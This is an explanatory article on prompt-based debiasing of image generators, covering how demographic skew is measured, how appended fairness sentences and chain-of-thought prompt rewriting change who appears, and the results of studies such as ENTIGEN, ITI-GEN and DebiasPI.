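# Prompt-based debiasing of image generators: added fairness wording and chain-of-thought prompt rewriting

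## Why image generators draw the same kinds of people, and how skew is measured

Image generators, or text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Qwen-Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 2, produce pictures from a written description called a prompt. A neutral prompt asks for a person without stating gender, race, age or any other demographic attribute, and the people it produces tend to look alike. "A photo of a CEO" mostly produces men, and "a photo of a nurse" mostly produces women. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) found that more than two-thirds of the generated doctors and CEOs had light skin, and that dark skin was noticeably more common in low-status jobs. A generator's demographic skew is the gap between the mix of people it draws and a stated target mix.

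Prompt-based debiasing tries to narrow that gap by changing the prompt without changing the model. This makes the method inexpensive and lets people use it with commercial systems whose internals they cannot modify.

### From prompt to picture

Most current image generators share one design. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), breaks it into components. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. In many systems the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To save computing power, models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end.

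The words enter at every denoising step. The network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the embedding and once without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, write the standard rule in this form:

ε = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the embedding of the prompt, and s is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution. A larger s makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

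When a prompt asks for a portrait of a CEO without specifying gender, skin tone or age, the image generator has to fill in those details, and it tends to choose whatever was most probable in training. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four generators for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 all drew a white couple.

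Better prompt-following does not seem to fix this. On the benchmark's neutral prompts, GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images but still had the highest average stereotype score of the four models, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. These scores do not describe everyday prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype.

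### Where the skew comes from

The training images are the obvious source of this skew. Friedrich and colleagues picked out 1.83 million images of people in some 150 recognisable occupations from LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Women made up a larger share of the people in the arts and caregiving than in science and engineering.

The text encoder may add to this. If it places "doctor" close to "man", every later stage starts from that association. Friedrich and colleagues ran an association test on CLIP and found that pictures of men lay closer to pictures of engineering, and pictures of women closer to pictures of caregiving (effect size 0.57, p = 0.005). This evidence is a little indirect, because the test used CLIP's encodings of images and Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. Smith and colleagues also suspect the compression stage, which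 may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that were rare in training, but no measurement supports this yet.

Image generators can exaggerate the skew in their training data. Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each occupation and compared the share of women in them with the share in the training data, LAION-5B. The generated images were further from an even split than the training images in 56% of occupations, within four percentage points of them in 22%, and closer to even in the other 22%.

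Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that "amplification" is ambiguous without a baseline. Some researchers compare generated images with real-world statistics, which doesn't show whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training data or copied it. Roos and colleagues also cite work by Seshadri and colleagues showing that much of the apparent amplification, though not all of it, disappears after accounting for the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts.

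Roos and colleagues found that skew also depends on the settings used to generate images, which most audits ignore. In models they trained on small test datasets, a low guidance scale produced less skew than the training data contained, and a high one produced more. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", changing only the number of denoising steps moved the share of men between 94.9% and 98.7%. This change is small compared with the skew itself, but because skew depends on both the model and its settings, a before-and-after comparison of prompts has to keep the settings fixed.

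### Three ways to change the words

The simplest intervention adds a sentence or clause to the prompt that states a fairness norm or asks for diversity without specifying who should be shown. For example, a user might add "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to "a photo of a lawyer". In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) call such additions "ethical interventions", following earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, and introduce a benchmark, ENTIGEN, to test them on image generators.

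Prompt rewriting replaces the user's prompt before the generator runs, usually with one written by a language model. In Nizam and Davis's system, "a doctor" becomes a set of prompts such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", and the system uses each one as often as the chosen target requires. The new prompts name the attribute instead of leaving it to the generator.

In chain-of-thought rewriting, the language model writes out its reasoning about possible bias before it rewrites the prompt. Given "a photo of a CEO", it might write that the prompt leaves gender, age and ethnicity open and that generators usually draw an older white man, then produce "a photo of a CEO, a South Asian woman in her forties, in her office". Dai and colleagues describe a similar method, Fair-Pro, in which the language model inside Qwen-Image checks a prompt for demographic assumptions and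 rewrites its own system prompt, the standing instructions for interpreting users' prompts.

The alternative is to retrain the model, which takes computing power and access to its weights but can reduce bias substantially. In a comparison in *LightFair* (2025), one fine-tuning method lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's gender-bias score from 0.73 to 0.38.

### Putting a number on skew

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures for "a photo of a CEO", and 90 show men and 10 show women. Papers score this split in several ways, and a higher score means more skew on some measures and less on others.

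Bansal and colleagues use a diversity score, |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of pictures of each group. With 90 pictures of one group and 10 of the other, the score is |90 − 10| / 100 = 0.80. Despite the name, a lower score means more diversity: 0 is an even split, and 1 means everyone pictured belongs to one group.

Normalised entropy runs the other way. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) defines it as

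−Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is each group's share and n the number of groups. For the CEO pictures this gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47. High is good, and 1 is an even split. The measure copes with any number of groups, but it is kind to moderate skew: 70 men and 30 women already earn 0.88.

Mean absolute deviation is the absolute difference between a group's observed share and its equal share, averaged over prompts. A lower score means less skew. The CEO prompt, with an observed share of 0.9 and an equal share of 0.5, scores |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.40. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for MAGBIG, a benchmark of occupations and adjectives in nine languages.

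Fairness Discrepancy comes from older work on generative models. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) defines it as the straight-line distance between the target shares and the generated shares, ‖p_target − p_generated‖₂. With an equal target, the CEO pictures score √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Lower scores are again better. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the same name for the difference between one group's target and generated shares, which would give 0.40 for the same pictures. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

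| Measure | 90 men, 10 women | Even split | All one gender | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | low |
| Normalised entropy | 0.47 | 1 | 0 | high |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | low |
| Fairness Discrepancy | 0.57 | 0 | 0.71 | low |

The number of groups also affects how to interpret a score. With five racial groups and a target of 20% each, a generator that draws only one group has a mean absolute deviation of 0.32, so a race score of 0.24 is far worse than a gender score of 0.24.

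It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If every plumber is a man and every nurse a woman, the signed deviations are +0.5 and −0.5, and their average is zero. Friedrich and colleagues found in MAGBIG that signed averages were near zero for models with strong skews in both directions. Pooling the pictures from all prompts before scoring them hides these skews in the same way.

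### Chance and wording

A generator that draws two groups with equal probability rarely produces an evenly split batch, and with nine pictures it never can because nine is odd. The most even split is five to four, which has a diversity score of 1/9 and occurs 49% of the time. A split of six to three (score 3/9) occurs 33% of the time, seven to two (5/9) 14%, eight to one (7/9) 3.5%, and nine to none (1) 0.4%. The expected score is therefore about 0.27.

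ENTIGEN uses nine pictures per prompt, so a perfectly even generator would score about 0.27 on average and could not score 0. Adding more professions does not lower this expected score, because the formula takes the absolute difference within each profession before summing. Discarding pictures raises it. Bansal and colleagues leave out images when the labeller could not decide the person's gender or skin colour, which was common with Stable Diffusion because it often drew several people at once. If only five usable pictures remain, the expected score of an even generator is 0.375.

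Larger batches reduce the skew that arises by chance. At 100 pictures, an even generator has an expected diversity score of about 0.08 and an expected mean absolute deviation of about 0.04. The MAGBIG charts include a line for what chance alone would produce, which is good practice but still uncommon. Friedrich and colleagues simulated it with a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the value for 100 coin flips, so their line sits near 0.08 rather than 0.04 and makes the models' skew look somewhat closer to chance than it is.

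Neutral changes in wording can also shift the mix of people. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that differed only in a neutral noun and had people label about 2,000 of the results by hand. "A photo with the face of an individual" produced 18.6% women, while the same prompt with "a person" produced 54.8%. To tell whether a fairness sentence shifts the mix because of what it says about fairness, researchers therefore need to compare it with rewordings unrelated to fairness.

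### Who labels the people in the pictures

All of these scores depend on labels. A person in a generated picture has no actual gender or race, so researchers record perceived attributes instead. They can use CLIP to compare the picture with captions such as "a man" and "a woman", and take the caption that fits best as the label. FairFace is a classifier built to label faces by race, gender and age. Vision-language models such as GPT-4o can label a picture by answering questions about it. Human annotators are slow and expensive, so they usually label only a subset as a check.

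The software labels gender well in clear portraits. In Friedrich and colleagues' check for MAGBIG, FairFace matched human labels on 93.2% of 250 Stable Diffusion images and self-reported gender on 97.3% of a database of photographs of real people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that FairFace labelled gender almost perfectly on faces from eight generators. Agreement was lower on older pictures. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found that CLIP agreed with human annotators on 78–85% of images for gender and 67–78% for skin colour, and stopped using it for skin colour.

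Studies disagree on how accurately classifiers label race in generated images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that CLIP and FairFace were both correct in 95–96% of cases, and DeepFace, a weaker classifier, in 88%. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP matched human annotators on only 48–55% of images. The test images probably explain most of the difference. The 95% figure comes from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women", which tend to produce images where race is unmistakable. *EquiSteer* used ordinary profession prompts, with and without a debiasing method, and the resulting images are much closer to those used to measure skew. Its two human annotators agreed with each other on race only about 80% of the time. GPT-4o did far better than CLIP, agreeing with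 one annotator on 95% of images and with the other on 83–86%.

Errors of this size can change a result. CLIP labelled only 26% of the white people drawn by SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, as white, and labelled many of the others Latino or Asian. Since SDXL draws mostly white people by default, CLIP understated the original skew. On the same set of pictures, Gaintseva and colleagues' method cut the race gap by 35% when CLIP labelled the pictures (0.145 to 0.095) and by 65% when GPT-4o did (0.243 to 0.085). CLIP's errors hid part of a real improvement here, but with another method or generator, such errors could just as easily produce the appearance of an improvement where there was none.

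Small error rates matter too. Teo and colleagues give the relation for two groups:

measured share of men = p · α_m + (1 − p) · (1 − α_w)

where p is the true share of men, and α_m and α_w are the classifier's accuracy on men and on women. Take the 90 men and 10 women again, with a classifier that is right 97% of the time on both. The measured share of men is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876, and the diversity score falls from 0.80 to 0.75 although no picture has changed. In Teo and colleagues' tests on a face generator, a classifier of about 97% accuracy misjudged the share of women by 5% of its true value. One earlier debiasing method had reported a gain of 2.35%, smaller than that error. Anyone who knows the two accuracies can solve the equation for p, and Teo and colleagues' correction does so.

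Vision-language models differ in how often they give a definite answer. Dai and colleagues had two of them classify the same Qwen-Image pictures. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the pictures and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. The two models gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of the pictures. The gap in stereotype rates arose mostly because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" for 60% of the pictures from neutral prompts.

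However accurate a classifier is, it can only measure skew among the categories it uses. FairFace has two genders, so a study that relies on it cannot count non-binary people. Ethnic categories vary between studies. The entropy framework above uses Asian, Black, Indian and White, and *EquiSteer* adds Latino. A generator that drew the first four groups equally and never drew a Latino person would score a perfect 1 with four categories and 0.86 with five. Some attributes are also hard to see in a picture. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, Dai and colleagues' judges mostly answered "neither", so a low rate of stereotypes for these attributes does not show that a model is fair.

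### Which mix counts as fair

All the scores above measure distance from a target distribution, which somebody has to choose. The usual target is an equal share for each group. The main alternative is to match real statistics, such as a country's census or the make-up of an occupation. For scenes set in the past, the target may be the historical facts.

The choice of standard can reverse the verdict on an intervention. Suppose 10% of the workers in some trade are women. A generator that draws 90 men and 10 women matches the labour statistics exactly but is 0.40 away from equal shares. An intervention that makes it draw 50 of each achieves equal shares but moves it 0.40 away from the labour statistics. Real generators often miss both standards. Smith and colleagues cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US workforce.

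Using population statistics as the target also requires choosing which population to use. Friedrich and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model with users worldwide has no single correct reference population, so they use equal shares as a reasonable default. Nizam and Davis let the user choose equal shares, national or global figures, or a custom mix. Their language model then looks up the numbers and logs its sources. In one example for doctors, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. This does not settle what is fair, nor do Nizam and Davis claim that it does, but it records the target so that others can dispute it.

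Official statistics use racial categories, but images show skin tone, and the two do not correspond exactly. Nizam and Davis therefore write prompts with racial labels but evaluate the results on the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' scale of six skin types. When the target is a racial mix, they can report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction. They compute an exact distance from the target only when it was set in skin tones from the start.

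A target doesn't specify how close a generator must come to it. Smith and colleagues found that most studies measure a distance but never state what distance would pass. Friedrich and colleagues are an exception, accepting anything from 46% to 54% women in their Stable Diffusion audit. Even this rule needs a large sample, because with their 250 pictures per occupation, a generator equally likely to draw women and men would fall outside the range by chance nearly one time in five.

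## How added words change who appears, and what they cannot change

### Pictures as a mixture of groups

The pictures that a generator makes for a neutral prompt such as "an engineer" are a mixture of groups. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, start from this formula, apart from the choice of letters:

p(x | u) = Σₐ p(a | u) · p(x | u, a)

Here u is the prompt, x is a picture and a is a group, such as women. The first factor, p(a | u), is that group's share of the pictures. The second, p(x | u, a), describes what the pictures of that group look like, including faces, clothes, surroundings and every other demographic attribute.

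Prompt rewriting can replace the first factor. Suppose a program picks a group from a distribution of its own, q(a), and writes the group into the prompt, so that "an engineer" becomes "a female engineer" half the time and "a male engineer" the other half. If the generator follows the added word, the output becomes

p′(x | u) = Σₐ q(a) · p(x | u, a)

The shares now come from q, and the second factor is the same as before. Changing the prompt can shift the visible shares, but it leaves the network's weights and associations unchanged, so anyone who sends "an engineer" straight to the generator still gets the old mix.

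### FairT2I's derivation

Sakurai and Sato reach the same procedure by a longer route, through the way diffusion models make pictures. At each denoising step, the network estimates the score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would most increase its log-probability. Taking the gradient of the mixture gives

∇ log p(x | u) = Σₐ p(a | x, u) · ∇ log p(x | u, a)

The score for "an engineer" is a weighted average of the scores for "a male engineer" and "a female engineer". The weights are the probabilities that the unfinished picture shows a man or a woman. These are hard to compute, so Sakurai and Sato assume they don't depend on the picture. This lets them replace p(a | x, u), the probability of group a given picture x and prompt u, with p(a | u), for which they can choose any distribution. Because summing over many groups is slow, they draw one group at random and use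 only its score. In practice, this means adding a suffix such as "gender: non-binary" to the prompt.

Taken literally, the assumption is false, because naming a gender in the prompt would have no effect on a picture that carried no information about gender. But the procedure doesn't need the assumption. It draws one group per picture and keeps it through every denoising step, so the shares follow q by the mixture formula alone. Averaging the two scores with fixed weights of one half would favour pictures that fit both descriptions, such as androgynous faces, instead of producing half men and half women.

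For q itself, Sakurai and Sato use a Boltzmann distribution:

q(a) = exp(s(u, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(s(u, b) / T)

Here s is a score for how well a group fits the prompt, and raising the temperature T flattens the differences between groups. If s is the logarithm of each group's share in labour statistics, T = 1 reproduces those statistics. For an occupation that is 90% male, T = 2 gives 75% men, and the shares approach equality as T grows. A group with a recorded share of zero stays at zero at any finite temperature, which is a problem for non-binary people wherever the statistics record only men and women. Sakurai and Sato used equal shares in their experiments, and human raters found the pictures more diverse.

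The draw can only include listed groups. FairT2I has a language model list the groups for each prompt, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models tested, listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations.

### Why a fairness sentence has no target

A fairness sentence doesn't name a group, so it doesn't set q. It turns the prompt u into a longer prompt v, which changes the shares from p(a | u) to p(a | v). The new shares depend on what the generator associates with the added words. If "irrespective of their gender" resembles captions on pictures of women at work, the generator will produce more women, but nothing fixes how many more.

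An image generator normally starts each picture from fresh noise with no record of earlier ones, so it can't follow a run of men with a woman to even things up, as a human illustrator given the same instruction could. An instruction to show equal numbers of men and women describes a set of pictures, so a portrait of one person can neither satisfy nor violate it. The shares reach the target only if p(a | v) happens to equal that target.

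In *ITI-GEN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared adding fairness sentences to prompts with naming the groups outright in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used five prompts, such as "a headshot of a doctor", and generated 200 pictures per prompt for each attribute. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split. For two groups, this is 0 when the split is even and ln 2 (0.693) when every picture shows the same group.

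| Attribute | Neutral prompt | Fairness sentence | Groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.143 | 0.00001 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.423 | 0.027 |
| Pale skin | 0.308 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Smile | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.004 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.371 |
| Moustache | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.241 |

The fairness sentence reduced the skew for gender and age and increased it for the other four attributes. For a single prompt, the gender scores would correspond to a change from about 89:11 to 76:24, which is still far from even. The moustache score is the maximum, so for each prompt, either all or none of the pictures showed a moustache. One likely reason is that the added sentence puts the word "moustache" into the prompt.

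Naming the groups produced an almost exactly even gender split, as the mixture formula predicts for words that the generator follows. It reduced the skew much less for eyeglasses and made it worse for moustaches.

### Fixed wording, random draws and quotas

Naming a group helps only if the named group varies from picture to picture. Adding "female" to every prompt sets q(women) to 1, and a generator that follows the word will draw no men. If it drew 90% men before, its distance from equal shares grows from 0.40 to 0.50, and the skew is now toward women. Rephrasing the prompts does not remove this overcorrection if every prompt still asks for a woman.

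A random draw with equal odds gets the shares right only on average, and one in eight batches of four will show only men or only women. Counted assignment avoids this by fixing the numbers in advance, for example two prompts for women and two for men. It requires a record of what has been assigned, which is easy to keep within a batch but harder for a public service whose users often want a single picture.

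In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several of these options with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, using news headlines about career success. When they offered "male" and "female" and let the system choose, 71% of the people were men. When they asked for 50% of each, 56% of 200 people were men. If each person were equally likely to be male or female, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so this result alone is weak evidence that the request failed.

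Bonna and colleagues' own method keeps a count for each group and tells the system to stop using a group once that group reaches its quota. In a batch of 50 with a target of 90% women, it produced 45 women and 5 men. With equal shares for nine racial groups, it produced five or six people from each. Bonna and colleagues also report an exact match for a target of 90% white people with the rest divided among the other eight groups, but their table shows 40 white people out of 50, or 80%. The target could not be met with every group present, because it left only five pictures for eight groups.

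The random draw should come from ordinary code, because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to choose one of four servers with equal probability and repeated the request 1,024 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each picked their least favoured server in about 0.1% of the calls, instead of 25%. In similar tests with other models, changing the order of the options changed which ones the models favoured, and raising the sampling temperature didn't fix the problem.

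A rewriter told to "choose an ethnicity at random" could therefore introduce its own skew. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a supplied random seed into a draw from the desired distribution. Showing a model all its previous choices also helped in their tests, but this again requires a record. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) cites earlier work in which letting the model run Python code reduced the bias.

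### Side effects and missed instructions

Correcting one attribute can worsen another, even when everything works. Take an illustrative example with invented numbers. A generator draws 90% of engineers as men, and 80% of the men and 90% of the women are white. The white share is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81

A rewriter then names men and women equally often and doesn't mention race:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

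Gender is now even, but the white share has risen from 81% to 85%. The racial mix within each gender is the same as before, but there are more women, and a larger proportion of women than men are white. To control both attributes, the rewriter has to sample gender and race jointly. Two genders, five racial groups and three age bands already make 30 combinations.

Now suppose the generator always follows "male" but draws a woman for only 80% of the prompts that say "female". Half the prompts ask for a woman, so women appear in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the pictures instead of 50%. The white share comes to 84% if the extra men are white as often as the other men. Someone who knows the failure rate can compensate by putting "female" in 62.5% of the prompts, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. But no choice of q could raise the share of women above 80%.

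*VersusDebias* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of correction. The system generates pictures for each occupation, has a vision-language model label them, and adds words for the underrepresented groups to a list. It repeats this for several rounds, keeps the list whose results came closest to the target, and draws from that list when a user submits a prompt. Each generator needs its own lists because generators fail in different ways.

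Naming a group may also change more than that group's share. The mixture formula assumes that "a female engineer" produces the same women the generator would sometimes have drawn for "an engineer", which is only approximately true. Luo and colleagues cite a case in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, where "a South Asian tennis player" produced a much lower share of women than "a tennis player". This might still fit the formula if the few South Asian players drawn from the neutral prompt were also mostly men.

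Bonna and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. DALL-E 3 drew men in 98.5% of 200 pictures without any intervention. When the prompt offered a choice of races and did not mention gender, the share of men fell to 54%. A different mix of races could hardly raise the share of women from 1.5% to 46% by itself. The comparison is imperfect because the later prompts also asked for a photograph of a single person facing forward, but some of the added words clearly affected an attribute they didn't name. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) calls this problem attribute entanglement and tries to prevent it by changing the model's attention layers, which a new prompt can't do.

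### Where words run out

Adding words to the prompt works well for the attributes that debiasing studies target most often. *Fair Queue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) generated 500 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether the people in them matched the prompt. They did more than 99% of the time for "male" and "female", and about 98% of the time for "young" and "old".

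Other attributes are harder to put into words, because some phrases have several meanings and others are too vague to pick out one appearance. Teo and colleagues give the example of "a woman with light hair", which doesn't specify the colour. Skin tone has the same problem, because everyday English has no agreed phrases for the six Fitzpatrick types and racial labels are a poor substitute. When Bonna and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 a list of races, everyone in the pictures had medium brown skin.

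Even a clear description fails if the generator can't draw what it describes. In the mixture, the fault is then in p(x | u, a), so no choice of q can fix it. Bonna and colleagues set a target heavily weighted towards light skin and still got none of the four palest shades on the ten-shade Monk scale. They tested only 50 pictures and measured skin tone by averaging the colour of the face, so shadows may explain part of the gap.

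More surprisingly, Stable Diffusion handles negation poorly. In Teo and colleagues' test, "with eyeglasses" produced eyeglasses 97.4% of the time, but asking for a person with "no" or "without" eyeglasses produced a person without them only 2.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the same version of the model, given only the prompt "a headshot of a person", drew eyeglasses in about 8% of pictures. Asking for no eyeglasses therefore seems to have added them to almost everyone. When Zhang and colleagues tried to balance the results by dividing their prompts equally between "with" and "without", 88% of the people wore eyeglasses, which is nearly as far from an even split as the original 8%.

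This probably explains why two studies got different results for pale skin. Zhang and colleagues got a nearly even split by naming the categories, while Teo and colleagues found that "without pale skin" worked only 7.8% of the time. A prompt can avoid the negation by naming the alternative, such as "dark skin". Many other negations can be reworded the same way. For example, a man without a moustache can be described as "clean-shaven".

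Newer generators still have trouble with negation. Teo and colleagues found a Fairness Discrepancy of 0.67 for eyeglasses with Stable Diffusion 3.0, close to the maximum of 0.71. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models and model variants on objects. The pictures were correct 85.0% of the time when the prompt specified a colour, such as "a red cup", but only 31.3% of the time when it excluded one, as in "a non-red cup", although most colours would have satisfied the second request. Swapping in a text encoder trained to handle negation raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

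Commercial systems do only slightly better. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measured automatic scorers' confidence that a thing was present in an image when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt negated it. Negation lowered confidence by about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, and by at most 0.038 for three open models. These figures look worse than they are, because average confidence was only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the thing. Neither benchmark focuses on demographic words, but the results are a reason to avoid fairness sentences such as "not only white men", which add the words "white men" to the prompt. A language model that rewrites the prompt first can turn the negation into a positive description.

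Prompt length is another limit. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or word pieces, including a start and an end marker. Basic Stable Diffusion software discards the rest, so a fairness sentence at the end of a long prompt may never reach the generator. Other encoders, such as T5, can take longer prompts. But Smith and colleagues note that developers often leave the encoder frozen while they train the generator, so the later stages cannot use any distinction that the encoder fails to make.

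### Learning the prompt from pictures

Zhang and colleagues address these limits by replacing the words with example photographs. ITI-GEN takes about 25 photographs for each category, such as people with and without eyeglasses, and uses CLIP to find the average difference between the two sets. It then learns three artificial tokens for each category's prompt, so that the difference between the two prompts points in the same direction as the difference between the photographs. A second training term keeps the new prompts close to the original. The generator doesn't change, and training takes about five minutes on one graphics card for a single attribute.

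ITI-GEN uses the prompts for each category equally often when generating images, so it still replaces p(a | u) with a chosen q(a). The learned tokens only make the categories easier for the generator to follow. They cut the eyeglasses score from 0.371 with ordinary words to 0.0002, and the score for gender, age, eyeglasses and smiling combined from 0.476 to 0.094.

Teo and colleagues object that two sets of photographs differ in more than the intended attribute. Smiling people may also differ in pose, hairstyle or accessories, and the tokens encode those differences too. Some of ITI-GEN's pictures showed cartoons, dogs or several distorted faces. For smiling and high cheekbones, which ordinary words express well, plain prompts gave better pictures and more even shares than ITI-GEN did.

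Teo and colleagues traced the damage to the early denoising steps, which set the picture's overall layout. The learned tokens drew the network's attention to unrelated regions and increased the influence of filler words such as "of". Their method, FairQueue, therefore uses the ordinary neutral prompt for the first fifth of the steps, then switches to the learned tokens and amplifies their effect. Human judges preferred its pictures to ITI-GEN's in 98.7% of comparisons for smiling and 67% for gender. FairQueue did not always make the shares more even, and for eyeglasses the Fairness Discrepancy rose slightly, from 0.014 to 0.025.

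Both methods feed learned numbers directly into the generator, and FairQueue also alters the generator's attention during denoising. Neither can therefore be used with commercial systems that accept only text.

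## Experiments with appended fairness sentences

### The first test and its controls

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues ran the first controlled test of fairness sentences. Their ENTIGEN benchmark contains 246 prompts about 25 professions, eight things people wear and three wedding scenes. Each neutral prompt has four to seven longer versions, most of which add a sentence about gender, skin colour or culture. As a control, one or two add an unrelated moral sentence, such as "if honesty is the best policy".

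Bansal and colleagues gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two small public models inspired by OpenAI's DALL-E, minDALL-E and DALL-E-mini. They made nine pictures per prompt with each model and used CLIP to label gender. The table gives the diversity scores for the 25 professions, where a lower score means a more even gender split.

| Words added to "a photo of a [profession]" | minDALL-E | DALL-E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
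|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a …" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if all individuals can be a … irrespective of their skin color" | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| "if all skin color can be a …" | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

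The evidence that fairness sentences help is clearest for Stable Diffusion. Both gender sentences lowered its gender score, from 0.84 to 0.71 and 0.66, while the sentences about honesty and compassion raised it. The skin-colour sentences also lowered the gender score, to about 0.75, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any demographic attribute.

The other two models don't follow this pattern. minDALL-E's score improved to 0.43 with one gender sentence and worsened to 0.87 with the other, although the two sentences express the same idea. With DALL-E-mini, the gender sentences lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.82, but the sentence about compassion lowered it further, to 0.71.

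Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If every profession kept all nine pictures, the difference between two scores in the same column would have a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.08. The two opposite changes in minDALL-E are each about three standard errors, so they are probably real. The advantage of compassion over gender in DALL-E-mini is only about one and a half standard errors.

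Bansal and colleagues conclude that the gender sentences improved gender diversity in all three models. Their table supports this for Stable Diffusion, more weakly for DALL-E-mini, and for minDALL-E with only one of the two wordings. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial generators, describes the ENTIGEN results more cautiously, as modest gains that vary with the wording.

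The results for prompts about clothing and accessories were no more encouraging. Measured with CLIP, DALL-E-mini scored 1.0 with and without the gender sentence. Stable Diffusion's score fell from 0.93 to 0.83 with the gender sentence, but slightly further, to 0.79, with the sentence about compassion.

The wedding prompts gave the most consistent results. Adding "from diverse cultures" lowered the score for Western versus non-Western scenes from 0.90 to 0.60 in minDALL-E, from 0.90 to 0.70 in DALL-E-mini and from 0.92 to 0.33 in Stable Diffusion. The unrelated sentences had little effect. These results come from only three prompts, for a bride, a groom and a wedding.

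### Human ratings and unusable pictures

Human annotators checked only two of the 25 professions, police officers and doctors. That leaves at most 18 pictures for each model and wording, so changing one person's gender can move the score by 0.11.

The human ratings partly contradict CLIP's. In the ratings for minDALL-E, "irrespective of their gender" slightly increased the skew (from 0.50 to 0.56) and "if all genders can be" reduced it (to 0.38), the reverse of CLIP's ranking. For Stable Diffusion, the gender sentences lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.68 and 0.71, but the sentence about honesty lowered it further, to 0.53. There are too few pictures to tell from the human ratings which wording works best. The ratings also don't show that a fairness sentence works better than an unrelated one.

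The sentences also made many pictures unusable. Annotators judged whether each picture showed a recognisable person and matched its prompt. For the two professions, an average of 8.5 of Stable Diffusion's nine pictures passed with the neutral prompt, but only 3 passed with the gender sentence and 3.5 with the skin-colour sentence. DALL-E-mini's average fell from 8.5 to 5.5 with the gender sentence and 5 with the skin-colour sentence, while minDALL-E's stayed at about 4 throughout. Losses were smaller for the clothing and wedding prompts. The abstract's claim that the sentences preserve image quality does not hold for the professions.

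Part of the problem was that Stable Diffusion often generated images of several people. Excluding these images from the diversity scores is questionable, because an image of several different people may be a reasonable response to a sentence about "all individuals".

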